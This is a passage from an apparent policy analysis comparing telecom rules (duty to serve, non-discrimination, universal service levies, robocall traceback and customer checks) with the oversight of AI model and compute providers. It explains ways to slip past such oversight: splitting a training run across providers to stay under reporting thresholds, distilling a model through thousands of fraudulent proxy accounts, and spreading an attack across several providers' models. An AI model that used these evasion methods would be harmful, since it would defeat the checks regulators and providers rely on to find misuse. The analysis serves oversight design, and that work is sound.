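That leaves the duty to serve customers and the duty to treat them alike. In July 2026, Ramzanali asked a Senate subcommittee to consider barring AI model providers from discriminating "unreasonably or unjustly" among similarly situated customers in price, speed or service quality. The testimony's main example was Windsurf, which made an AI code editor and bought access to Anthropic's Claude models.

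On 5 May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, as Ramzanali and Rajan recount, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold a competing product, Claude Code. Some frustrated users left Windsurf. OpenAI's purchase never closed. Google hired away Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition, another maker of coding tools, then bought most of what remained.

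Ramzanali and Rajan advocate a rule against this conduct, and their account leaves out part of Anthropic's possible defence. A supplier could reasonably worry about sending its newest model to a company that its main competitor was about to own. But Kaplan stated the motive in this case, and the decision had no apparent connection with safety.

Compute providers can discriminate too. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation which found that one of the largest cloud companies had pushed a startup down the queue for leading chips to serve a partner that develops models. Their bill covers model providers, so it would not apply to the cloud company as a provider of compute. Narechania and Sitaraman include chips and cloud computing in their version of the duty.

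The sample bill in *AI Neutrality* copies much of Section 202. It would also ban providers from favouring their own businesses, investors and partners when computing power is short, and require them to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service. Providers could still sell faster or slower service at different prices.

Ramzanali and Rajan believe this would have protected Windsurf. That depends on whether a startup about to join OpenAI is "similarly situated" to an independent one, a phrase the bill doesn't define. The bill's definition of a foundation model is also so broad that it would cover almost any statistical software that turns inputs into outputs, including a spam filter.

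A blogger writing as vrypan would go further and make model providers full common carriers. They could charge whatever customers would pay, but could not restrict any lawful use of the answers, including distillation, in which a customer trains another model to imitate the first model's answers. Telephone customers can build a competing service over a company's lines, but they can't reproduce its exchange by making calls. Applying vrypan's rule to dangerous capabilities would be a serious mistake, because a customer could buy enough answers to reproduce some of a model's hacking ability in an open-weight model, where the original provider's safeguards would no longer apply.

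### Switching between cloud companies

European law mostly approaches fairness in cloud computing by making it easier for customers to switch providers, much as American law did by letting telephone customers keep their numbers. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets a cloud customer switch with no more than two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It may charge no more than its own costs for the switch, and from 12 January 2027 it may charge nothing.

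Companies that rent out basic computing power must also take reasonable steps to help a customer who switches get comparable results on the new provider's machines. This is harder than moving a telephone number because an AI company may have written its software for one family of chips, and rewriting it can cost more than any exit fee.

Regulators are also examining the largest cloud companies. In July 2025 an inquiry group at Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that competition in cloud services was not working well. It recommended that the authority investigate whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status", which would let the authority write conduct rules for each company. That November, the European Commission opened investigations into whether the two companies' cloud services should be subject to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms.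 It aimed to finish in about a year.

Cloud switching rules cover fees, contracts and technical obstacles to leaving a provider. They may make cloud computing cheaper, but they do not help a government find out who is running a dangerous model. A customer whose provider starts questioning its activity can use the same rights to move elsewhere. The rules would fit better with safety oversight if providers could keep records of suspected misuse after a customer left, and pass them on where the law allowed.

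### When safety calls for unequal treatment

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the first partners.

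This was discrimination in the ordinary sense, since most would-be customers could not buy the model at any price. But it might not be "unjust or unreasonable" under a rule like Section 202. A company that maintains a widely used operating system can use what it learns from the model to repair millions of computers, while an unknown customer with a new account might do anything with it. A regulator could easily find that the two are not similarly situated, or that the danger justifies treating them differently. The duty to serve is similarly flexible, because a stranger's demand for a powerful hacking tool need not be a "reasonable request".

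The choice of partners is harder to judge. By Ramzanali and Rajan's account, all four of those companies had invested in Anthropic. They also run or supply a large share of the world's computers, which is a strong security reason to include them. A small security firm that was left out could suspect favouritism, and an outsider would struggle to confirm it or rule it out. The choice would be easier to judge, and would require much less trust, if the provider published its criteria and admitted anyone who met them.

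The sample bill deals poorly with this problem. It would let providers refuse customers who are controlled by foreign adversaries or who appear on certain government lists, but most people whom Anthropic turned away from Mythos Preview were presumably on no list. Under the bill's security exception, nothing in the bill requires a company to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this exception removes a duty that the bill never imposed and doesn't permit providers to refuse anyone.

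Ramzanali and Rajan clearly meant something else, because elsewhere they call for exceptions covering misuse that creates security risks. Changing a few words would fix the mistake. Even then, the exception would cover malicious activity, but a restricted release turns away people who have done nothing wrong. A workable law would need to let providers restrict a model because of what it can do.

Such permission would be easy to abuse. Under it, Anthropic could have told Windsurf that its monitoring was inadequate while letting Claude Code use the same models under the same conditions. A developer could also keep its best model for its own products for six months and call the delay a safety precaution. Either explanation could be true, just as AT&T was right that badly designed equipment could do some damage to its network. The problem was that AT&T judged the danger while profiting from the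 ban.

The FCC eventually took that judgement away from AT&T by setting technical limits. A similar approach could separate two decisions about a restricted model. Government testers would decide whether the model was dangerous enough to restrict, using evidence such as the UK AI Security Institute's network tests. A regulator would then check whether the provider applied its access criteria evenly, including to its own products and investors.

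Ramzanali's testimony proposes both mandatory government testing before release and a ban on discrimination, but it does not explain how the two would work together. Testing a model also could not show whether a particular customer was trustworthy, which would require identity checks and evidence about past conduct.

Someone would still have to hear complaints from refused customers. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that Congress could give enforcement to the FTC, the FCC or another agency, and perhaps also let states and private companies sue. Private lawsuits over this kind of refusal would be risky, because a provider that wrongly turned away a customer could owe damages, while one that served an attacker would owe nothing under the neutrality law. Its lawyers would therefore tell it to serve doubtful customers. Yet serving an attacker is the worse mistake, because a court can compensate a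 startup for lost business but can't undo a large attack.

A better arrangement would send these complaints to an agency with security expertise and protect providers that had followed published criteria in good faith. The agency would have to work quickly, because the five months the FCC has to investigate a complaint might be most of a model's time as the leading product. Restrictions should also expire unless the provider renews them with fresh evidence, since a model is no longer worth withholding once equally capable ones are widely available.

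Non-discrimination rules meet some of the four conditions for a telecom rule, though mainly when their purpose is fair competition. They can reach frontier developers that sell access through their own services, and prices, delays and usage limits are easy to measure. But a provider often can't observe whether two customers are similarly dangerous, especially if an application sits between it and the users, and no simple quantity measures that danger. The rules don't meet the condition that harm comes from customers' use, because they target the provider's own conduct, but a fairness rule doesn't need to meet it. For dangerous capabilities, a well-drafted rule would at best not obstruct oversight and could expose false claims of safety.

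### Whether competition makes the duty unnecessary

One counterargument is that customers can protect themselves by switching suppliers. Market shares have shifted quickly. Ramzanali and Rajan cite figures showing that OpenAI's share of business spending on model access fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27 percent by late 2025, when Anthropic had 40 percent and Google had 21 percent. Windsurf's product lets users choose from more than 20 models. As with AOL's instant messaging, a mandate is less necessary when customers can easily use several suppliers at once.

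Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a market can have a series of temporary monopolies, and that a developer with the best model for six months could do lasting damage to a competitor's product. They add that if models become able to improve themselves, a temporary lead could become permanent. The Windsurf case partly supports the first point, because customers left within days even though other models were available. But a single case does not show that startups regularly face this treatment. A requirement to give reasonable notice before cutting off a customer, with an exception for urgent security threats, would address much of the harm and be less burdensome than a general duty.

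Competition protects refused customers least when they want the most dangerous models, because only one or two companies may have them. Governments also have the strongest reason to limit access to those models. As more companies catch up, refused customers have more alternatives, and the case for a duty to serve weakens. But an attacker refused by one provider can also turn to the others, and none of the four duties requires the first provider to warn them.

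## Universal service and access to computing power

The duty to serve determines who may buy telephone service, but it is little help to a farmer ten miles from the nearest line if the connection costs $30,000 to build. Universal service determines who can afford to buy and who pays the rest of the cost.

AT&T once built much of the subsidy for universal service into its prices. It charged more than cost for some services, such as long-distance calls, and used the surplus to keep others cheap. This couldn't last once competitors could undercut the overpriced services, so the Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the hidden subsidies with an open levy on carriers. The Act defines universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services", which the FCC updates as technology changes.

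Clement's opinion in the federal appeals case *Consumers' Research versus Federal Communications Commission* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) describes the four programmes the levy supports. Lifeline usually takes $9.25 a month off a poor household's phone bill. The High Cost programme pays carriers to serve rural and remote places at roughly city prices. E-Rate gives schools and libraries discounts on communications services, and the fourth programme offers similar discounts to rural hospitals and clinics.

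### How the levy works

Every quarter the FCC sets a contribution factor, the percentage of interstate and international revenue that carriers must pay into the fund. The Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), a private non-profit that runs the fund for the FCC, first estimates what the programmes will cost and adds up the revenue that carriers expect to collect from customers. The factor is essentially that cost divided by that revenue.

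The FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) sets out the whole calculation. The fund needed $2,003.1 million, of which $1,079.1 million was for the High Cost programme, $550.7 million for schools and libraries, $190.3 million for Lifeline and $183.0 million for rural health care. Carriers expected revenue of $7,221.9 million. That figure includes the levy itself, because carriers bill their customers for it, so the FCC subtracts the fund's needs to avoid charging the levy on the levy. It then takes off 1 percent for bills that carriers will not pay. In millions of dollars:

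(7,221.9 − 2,003.1) × 0.99 = 5,166.6

2,003.1 ÷ 5,166.6 = 0.3877

The FCC rounds up to a factor of 38.8 percent. Carriers may pass the cost on to customers but may not add a markup. On a bill with $10 of interstate charges, the universal service charge could be at most $3.88.

Expected revenue for the fourth quarter fell to $6,909.9 million, according to USAC's *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Quarterly Contribution Base for the Fourth Quarter* (2026). If the fund had needed the same amount as before, the contribution factor would have risen to 41.3 percent. It rose to 42 percent, as Neenan's *USF Contribution Factor to Hit 42 Percent in Q4* (2026) reports, so the drop in revenue explains about three-quarters of the increase. The factor for the first quarter of 2027 is 48.3 percent, the third record in a row according to Neenan's *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in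 First Quarter of 2027* (2026). USAC's *Contribution Factors* lists it at 29 percent in spring 2023.

The contribution factor rises faster than the revenue base shrinks because the FCC subtracts the fund's needs from the base, then divides those needs by what remains. With half the revenue and the same needs, the third-quarter factor would have been about 126 percent, more than three times the actual factor.

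The levy's base is shrinking because customers have moved away from the services that carry it. By September 2025 it was more than 47 percent smaller than ten years earlier, according to a Broadband Breakfast article reposted on longform.social. The fund now spends much more on broadband than on voice (Broadband Breakfast, *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected at 37.6% in 2026*, 2025), so people who still pay for long-distance calls are subsidising the broadband that is replacing those calls.

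The FCC reduced the third-quarter increase by putting $125 million of unused funds towards the schools programme. Without that money the factor would have been 42.3 percent, the figure the analyst Billy Jack Gregg had predicted days earlier in Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected to Reach Record 42.3%* (2026). Using leftover money can delay an increase but does not stop the base from shrinking.

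### The courts and the search for new contributors

Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, has spent years trying to have the levy struck down. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it argued that Congress had unconstitutionally given away its power by letting the FCC set the rate, and that the FCC had in turn improperly handed power to USAC. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in June 2025. As Lide and Stokes (2026) explain in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, the Court found that Congress had guided and limited the FCC's discretion enough. For example, the Act requires the FCC to raise a "sufficient" sum, which the Court read as setting both a minimum and a maximum.

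The same group won on narrower grounds in October 2026. The Fifth Circuit held that the FCC needed specific permission from Congress to create USAC and never received it. The court cancelled the factor for the last quarter of 2025, which the FCC had based on USAC's projections. Lide and Stokes see no reason why the same argument would fail against the factors for later quarters, although carriers must keep paying for now. A legislature that wanted a similar fund for AI could avoid this problem by naming the administrator in the statute.

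Neither ruling changes who pays. Gregg wants broadband providers to contribute. Broadband providers and Carr, the FCC's chair, want large technology companies to contribute too. These companies depend on the networks that the fund helps to build, and their revenue is growing. But the Act puts the duty on carriers that provide "interstate telecommunications services", and US law probably treats what an AI company sells as an information service, if it fits the Act at all. Congress would almost certainly have to change the law to make AI companies contribute.

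A levy on compute and inference providers would also help oversight by giving a government a regularly updated list of providers and their revenue, because the administrator would need to know who they are to collect the money. In telecom, USAC had revenue reports from 3,191 contributors for the fourth quarter of 2026 and estimated revenue for another 199 that should have filed. The list of AI providers would omit the smallest ones if the levy copied the telecom exemption for minor contributors.

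The rate would matter, though, because customers can avoid a levy on inference providers by running an open-weight model on their own machines, where no provider is watching for misuse. Few would do this at 2 percent, but many would at a rate close to the telephone one, and the levy's base would start to shrink for much the same reason as the telephone fund's.

### Public money for computing power

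AI has no equivalent of the telephone fund, but several governments now pay for computing power in other ways. The US National Science Foundation began piloting the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Researchers and teachers apply for time on government supercomputers, or for cloud credits and access to models donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Like E-Rate in telecom, the pilot helps institutions rather than households.

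California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It requires a group of academics, state officials and others to design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but this provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The law also requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, whether or not they use CalCompute.

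India has gone furthest in subsidising the chips themselves. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about 10,400 crore rupees (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years. Private cloud companies offer their chips through a government portal, and the state pays up to 40 percent of the cost for approved startups, researchers and public bodies. By late 2025 the portal offered more than 38,000 chips at around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour.

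Proposals to guarantee everyone access to AI are much vaguer. At a Brookings event in December 2025, Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the institution's technology centre, warned of an "AI chasm" between communities. Chris Lewis, the president of Public Knowledge, blamed a lack of political will for the failure to apply telecom principles such as universal service to AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested a more concrete idea in 2024, "universal basic compute", in which everyone would receive a share of a future model's computing capacity that they could use, sell or give away.

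The largest telecom programme addresses the problem of distance, which hardly matters for AI inference. An inference provider can answer a request from a remote farm for about the same cost as one from a city, as long as the farm has a decent connection. *AI Infrastructure Is a New Asset Class* (Tews, 2026) cites the analyst Roger Entner's observation that people with fibre connections run heavier AI workloads than people on slower lines. Some fibre customers may have bought it because they were already heavy users. Still, part of any gap in access to AI is a gap in broadband, which the existing fund tries to close. Tews would rather avoid new subsidies and thinks Congress should make it easier to build power lines.

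### Conditions attached to the money

A government can use a subsidy for oversight by attaching conditions to it. Under the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000, schools and libraries that take E-Rate discounts for internet access must filter out obscene images. In June 2026 the FCC began re-examining that law, along with children's screen time on subsidised networks, in *Ensuring Children’s Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services*. Since 2019 the FCC has barred carriers from spending universal service money on equipment from companies it considers a security threat. Carriers could still buy that equipment with their own money until broader bans followed.

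A public computing programme could impose similar terms. It could require anyone planning a large training run to describe it in advance, test the finished model for dangerous capabilities, protect the parameters from theft and report serious incidents. If the government owned the machines, it could enforce these terms without a law compelling a private compute provider to cooperate. India's government has less direct control because private companies own the chips, but it could refuse to subsidise a customer who broke the rules.

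These terms, however, would mostly bind universities and small companies, because a frontier developer that disliked them could decline the subsidy. Tews cites a Goldman Sachs projection that spending on AI infrastructure will total about $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031, an average of more than $1.2 trillion a year. The Universal Service Fund spends about $8 billion a year. Even a public programme of that size would give a government little influence over the companies most likely to train a dangerous model.

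Subsidy is more useful for paying outside researchers to study those models. The American pilot made safe and trustworthy AI one of its first research themes. But researchers sometimes lack access rather than money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 in the UK AI Security Institute's test, so a hundred runs would cost about $17,000. A university could afford that, although building the test network would cost extra. The institute also had versions of the models with the hacking safeguards switched off, which researchers can't get without the developer's agreement, however large their grant. Public computing power would therefore do more for work on open-weight models, whose internals researchers can examine without permission, and for experiments that involve training new models.

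It would also help if researchers did not depend on the companies they study for funding. A researcher who relies on a developer's donated credits has a reason to be careful about what they publish, even if the developer never interferes. A fund with secure revenue would remove that pressure, and a levy on AI companies could supply the revenue as long as the companies had no say over the grants.

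Universal service looks better suited to collecting money than to controlling danger when judged by the four conditions for a telecom rule. A state can usually reach the providers that pay the levy or receive the subsidy, and they know their own revenue. But neither revenue nor subsidy tracks harm, since a provider could pay its full share while serving an attacker. The condition that harm comes from customers' use hardly matters for a levy, but a subsidy increases the number of customers, including any who mean harm, and the payment system would not detect them.

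### What a guaranteed service could include

Promising AI to everyone conflicts with limiting a dangerous model to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The obvious solution is to promise only a basic tier, roughly as telecom law already does. When the FCC decides which services the universal service fund should support, it must consider whether a service is essential to education, health or public safety, and whether most residential customers have already chosen to subscribe to it. A restricted model would not meet the second criterion, because hardly anyone can subscribe. A basic tier would give households help with homework, translation and official forms, but exclude the most capable hacking tools.

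Keeping the tiers apart would be harder than it is in telecom, where improving the basic service over time mainly costs money. The FCC raised its benchmark download speed for broadband from 4 megabits per second in 2010 to 25 in 2015 and 100 in 2024. Unlike a faster connection, a better AI model might teach its user how to break into a network. If the law defined the basic tier as, say, a model no more than two years behind the best, it could eventually guarantee everyone a capability that the government was still trying to restrict. The definition should instead list the tasks the service must handle and exclude any model that government testers consider too dangerous for general release.

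Limiting how much computing each person gets would not keep the tiers separate either. At Lifeline's $9.25 a month, nineteen people's monthly allowances would cover the median cost of breaking into the institute's test network. Altman's version would let people sell their shares, so one buyer could easily collect enough. The safeguards on the public version of the model should block the task, and they do far more than the size of the allowance to make a basic tier safe to give away.

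Some people have a good reason to want what the basic tier excludes. A small rural hospital, for example, may need a powerful model to find flaws in its network but lack the money and security staff to qualify for restricted access. The government could pay a vetted security firm to run the model on the hospital's behalf, so the hospital could get its network repaired without anyone there needing an account.

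## Identifying customers and tracing misuse between providers

Limiting a powerful model to vetted users works only if providers know who their customers are, and an attacker who fails one provider's check can try another. American telephone companies have a similar problem with scam callers. A fraudster may buy service from a small internet-phone company, and the call may then pass through a wholesaler and another company before it reaches the victim's carrier. That carrier has no contract with the caller, and the companies in between earn money from the traffic.

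Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019 to curb illegal robocalls, and the FCC has since required each phone company to check the companies it accepts calls from. These rules are telecom's closest equivalent to a system for tracing AI misuse through resellers, and there are now five years of evidence on how well they work.

### Following a call back to its source

Suppose a fraudster calls a pensioner and makes a bank's number appear on the screen. Under the STIR/SHAKEN technical standards, described in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), the company that puts the call onto the network must attach a digital signature that identifies the company, gives the calling number and includes a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but can't confirm that right, and a C means it has no direct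 relationship with the caller. The pensioner's carrier verifies the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call.

This call should get a B at most, because the number belongs to the bank. But the company that signs the call chooses the grade, and it may want to keep the fraudster's business. Even an accurate A doesn't show that the caller is honest, since a fraudster can rent a number and use it openly. The signature can also be lost if the call crosses an older part of the telephone network, because the standards work only on internet-based networks.

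Every company that carries calls must also file an entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database, which the FCC opened in 2021. The entry identifies the company and describes how it keeps illegal calls off its network. The database had more than 11,000 entries in July 2026, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). Companies may accept calls directly only from listed companies, so a company the FCC removes can no longer deliver its customers' calls.

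If the pensioner reports the call, an industry group can trace it through a process called traceback. The group asks the pensioner's carrier which company delivered the call, then asks that company the same question, and so on until it reaches the company whose customer made the call. Each company has 24 hours to answer, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

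Two more duties are meant to stop the fraudster earlier. The company that sells service to the caller must know its customers and take "affirmative, effective measures" against illegal calls. Companies further along the call's path must take reasonable steps to ensure that the companies sending them calls are not passing on large volumes of illegal ones, a duty the FCC calls "know your upstream provider". The FCC has so far let companies decide how to comply with both duties.

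### The FCC's 2026 proposals

The FCC now thinks it left companies too much freedom. In April 2026 it asked for comments on a list of customer checks in *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026). Before providing service, a telephone company would collect each new or renewing customer's name, physical address, government identification number and a second telephone number. High-volume customers would also have to state why they wanted the service and give the IP addresses their calls would come from. The company would check these details against documents and keep the records for four years after the customer left, to match the time limit for prosecuting some illegal calls.

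In the notice, the FCC lists warning signs, such as a brand-new website, a virtual office or payment in cryptocurrency. It also rejects a suggestion from the Cloud Communications Alliance, an industry group, to let one company rely on checks another had already done. The FCC thought this could create a loophole and be as hard to comply with as the checks themselves. The notice's only firm proposal is a starting fine of $2,500 for each illegal call.

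In May the FCC proposed stricter rules for checking upstream providers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine summarises them as five duties: collect information about the provider, review its compliance record, verify what it says, monitor its traffic, and refuse or end service when the evidence is bad. The information would include the provider's ultimate owners and former names, which would help expose companies that sanctioned operators had set up under new names. Resellers that deal directly with callers would have to choose the A, B or C grade themselves, even if a larger company added the signature. The fine for a wrong grade would start at $1,000 per call.

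One reason the FCC gave for being stricter about providers than about customers is that there are far fewer providers. The United States had about 471 million retail telephone connections in 2024, but only 10,872 providers were in the database in April 2026. ZipDX, a conferencing company that campaigns against robocalls, found that just 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal traffic in the calls it analysed.

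Replies on the customer proposal were due by 27 July, according to Mondaq's *FCC Sets Comment Deadlines in the Expanded Know Your Customer Rulemaking Proceeding* (2026). No final version of either proposal had appeared by early December. In November the FCC did adopt a narrower rule requiring internet-phone companies to provide new national security certifications before they get direct access to US numbers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*.

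### Five years of results

The number of robocalls has fallen, but not by much. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimates that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019 and 52.5 billion in 2025, according to AARP. The total for the 12 months to June 2026 was 48.7 billion, the lowest since November 2022, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). YouMail's chief executive credits enforcement for part of the decline.

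These totals include legitimate automated calls, such as appointment reminders, so they can stay level while scams increase. That seems to have happened in 2025, when spam robocalls averaged 2.56 billion a month, up from 2.14 billion in 2024, according to the consumer group U.S. PIRG, as reported by The Independent. WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) reported that unwanted calls were declining by October 2026, but that victims of scam calls had lost an average of $3,973 in the first half of the year. PIRG's figure for the average loss to scam robocalls a year earlier was $3,690, according to CBS News.

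Signing has spread slowly. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8 percent of calls reached the receiving carrier with a signature that month, a record in the company's data, which come from providers that use its software. The main gap is among small carriers. TNS, another company that sells call-screening services, found that in 2025 the largest carriers signed 85 percent of the traffic between them, while smaller ones signed 17.5 percent.

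The grades are somewhat informative, since TransNexus classed 1.6 percent of A-graded calls as robocalls, compared with 7.8 percent of C-graded ones. But the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls gave 71 percent of their calls an A. Companies award these grades to their own paying customers, and the grades are least reliable when they come from the signers with the most robocalls as a share of their traffic.

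The FCC has removed many companies from the database, mostly over paperwork. In December 2024 it ordered 2,411 providers to correct their entries or explain why they should stay, and in August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 of them (FCC, 2025). An earlier group of 185 had all appeared in at least one traceback, either as the source or entry point of a suspicious call or because they ignored the traceback request. In September 2026 the FCC removed 14 more and gave other providers two days to start blocking their calls (FCC, 2026). In November it removed another eight for ignoring tracebacks.

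Removed companies sometimes come back under other names, which is one reason the FCC proposed tighter database rules in July. Some companies also keep doing business with known offenders. According to the May notice, downstream companies kept carrying scam calls from a provider called SK Teleco even after they had learned from repeated tracebacks that it was the source.

### Customer checks for computing power

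Proposals for customer checks in AI first focused on compute providers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) borrowed the idea from banking. Compute providers would verify any customer who rented more than a set amount of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would change as the technology did. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can suspend access to a rented chip at any time, whereas a seller loses control of a chip after the sale.

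In 2024, Heim and colleagues extended this to four roles for compute providers. As a securer, the provider protects models and data on its machines from theft. As a record keeper, it knows who its large customers are and how much computing they use. As a verifier, it checks customers' claims about their work, such as the size of a training run. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off customers who break the rules. Telephone companies already act as record keepers and enforcers under the robocall rules, and signing a call is a weak kind of verification. Those rules have no real equivalent of the securer, because a telephone company doesn't store anything as valuable to a thief as a frontier model's parameters.

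Much of the record keeper's information is already on the customer's bill, which shows the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours and the chip's top speed gives the most computing the customer could have done. A provider can tell training from inference by looking at patterns of chip use. Large-scale training traditionally keeps thousands of closely linked chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Inference usually runs on smaller groups of chips, and the load rises and falls with users' requests. This distinction is becoming less reliable because developers now do part of their training by having a model attempt tasks, which is itself inference, and rewarding the successes.

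Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and the law requires a report at 10^26 operations.

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

If each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, the provider could estimate from the bill alone that the customer used at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations. It would then know that the customer might have crossed the threshold, and it could ask the customer. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, the bill would be about $139 million, so the provider would notice this customer.

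But the company could split the work evenly among four providers. Each would run 2,500 chips for 290 days and perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold. Even the maximum calculated from the bill would be 6.25 × 10^25, so none would file a report. Training at four sites at once requires fast connections between them and may be slower. The company could more simply use all 10,000 chips at one provider for about 72 days, then copy the unfinished model to the next provider and continue there.

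No single provider can detect this, however careful it is. Someone has to add up the four records, so providers must report large customers well before they reach the legal threshold. If providers reported at 10^25, a company would have to divide the run among more than ten of them to stay hidden. The total would also be wrong if the company rented from each provider through a different shell company, so providers would need to identify the customer's real owners, as the FCC now proposes for telephone providers.

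The US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024. Cloud companies would have had to verify their foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for hacking. In practice, they would have had to check Americans too, because a company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement, and the proposal never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls and wrote the proposal, issued a separate rule on computing power in November 2026.

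Even a perfect version of the 2024 rule would mainly have revealed who was training large models. An attack like those on the UK AI Security Institute's test network costs too little for a compute provider to notice on a bill, so the inference provider has to find the people who use a finished model for an attack.

### Identity checks by inference providers

Inference providers have begun to check identities voluntarily, mostly for their more powerful products. In 2025 OpenAI started asking organisations that wanted access to some of its advanced models to have someone verify the account with a government ID. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026 OpenAI added its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, in which security professionals verify their identity to get fewer refusals on hacking-related work. Many companies that host open-weight models ask for little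 more than an email address and a payment card.

These checks are reasonable but limited. A document shows who opened an account, which helps investigators afterwards and may deter an amateur. But it is very weak evidence of what the person plans to do, and anyone who later steals the account gets its verified status. Providers therefore also need to monitor how customers use the model, much as the FCC expects telephone companies to check a customer again when a dormant account suddenly starts making thousands of calls.

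### Distillation through thousands of accounts

The best public test of account checks so far has come from companies using distillation to copy models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with the model, although Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

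These claims come from a competitor and a rival government. Distillation is also common and not in itself illegal, though Anthropic's terms restrict it. In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). But distillation could also copy a model's hacking ability.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could easily produce, so a limit on each account would have caught very little. Anthropic says that the companies bought access through proxy services, which resell Claude without permission. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them. Anthropic connected the accounts through shared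 internet addresses, patterns in the requests and information from other companies. It then tightened its checks on the account types the networks had exploited most, such as those for education and startups.

Stricter identity checks would have made this harder, since 24,000 accounts would have needed thousands of real identities, but they might not have prevented it, because people sell their identities. At a hypothetical price of $20 each, 24,000 identities would cost $480,000, which an AI company could easily afford. An individual criminal might not be able to, so identity checks probably work better against small attackers than against well-funded ones. Against the largest attackers, a provider has to find the links between accounts and cut off the reseller behind them.

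### An upstream-provider duty for resellers and routers

Many legitimate customers also reach models through a middleman, such as Cursor or a model-routing service, so an inference provider that checks only its direct customers will fail to identify many of the people using its models.

A rule like the FCC's would make the inference provider responsible for the middlemen it serves. Before selling to a router, the provider would find out who owned the company, how it identified its own customers and whether other providers had cut it off. The router would label each request with a code for the customer and a grade for how well it knew them. An A could mean the router had verified the customer's identity, a B that it had only an email address and a payment method, and a C that the request came from another reseller. The provider could then reserve its hacking tools for A-graded requests and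 answer ordinary questions at any grade.

OpenAI's developer documentation already recommends that applications send a "safety identifier" with each request, such as a scrambled version of the user's email address. If someone misuses the model through an application, OpenAI can block that user without cutting off the application's other users. An upstream-provider duty would make these identifiers compulsory and require the application to be able to match them to a person.

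Telecom experience suggests two changes to the FCC's design. Routers would have the same incentive as telephone companies to grade their customers generously, so an independent party should test the grades, for example by trying to open accounts with false documents. A public register of resellers would need stricter admission checks than the robocall database, which accepted thousands of companies with deficient filings and took years to remove some of them.

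The harder problem is knowing when to start a trace. The victim of a scam call can report the time and the number, but a company that finds an intruder in its network usually doesn't know whether a model helped, let alone whose. Investigators might recover the attacker's software and find an account key in it, but often the only evidence will be in the inference provider's records, and a contract requiring the provider to delete them would remove even that. Most AI traces would therefore have to begin with a provider noticing something suspicious, so the duty to trace would only be as effective as the provider's monitoring.

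An attacker can also divide the work, asking one provider's model to map a network and another's to write the code that breaks into it. Each provider would see what looks like a fairly ordinary request from a security professional. If both reported suspicious customers to a shared body, that body could spot the match, provided it could compare their customer codes.

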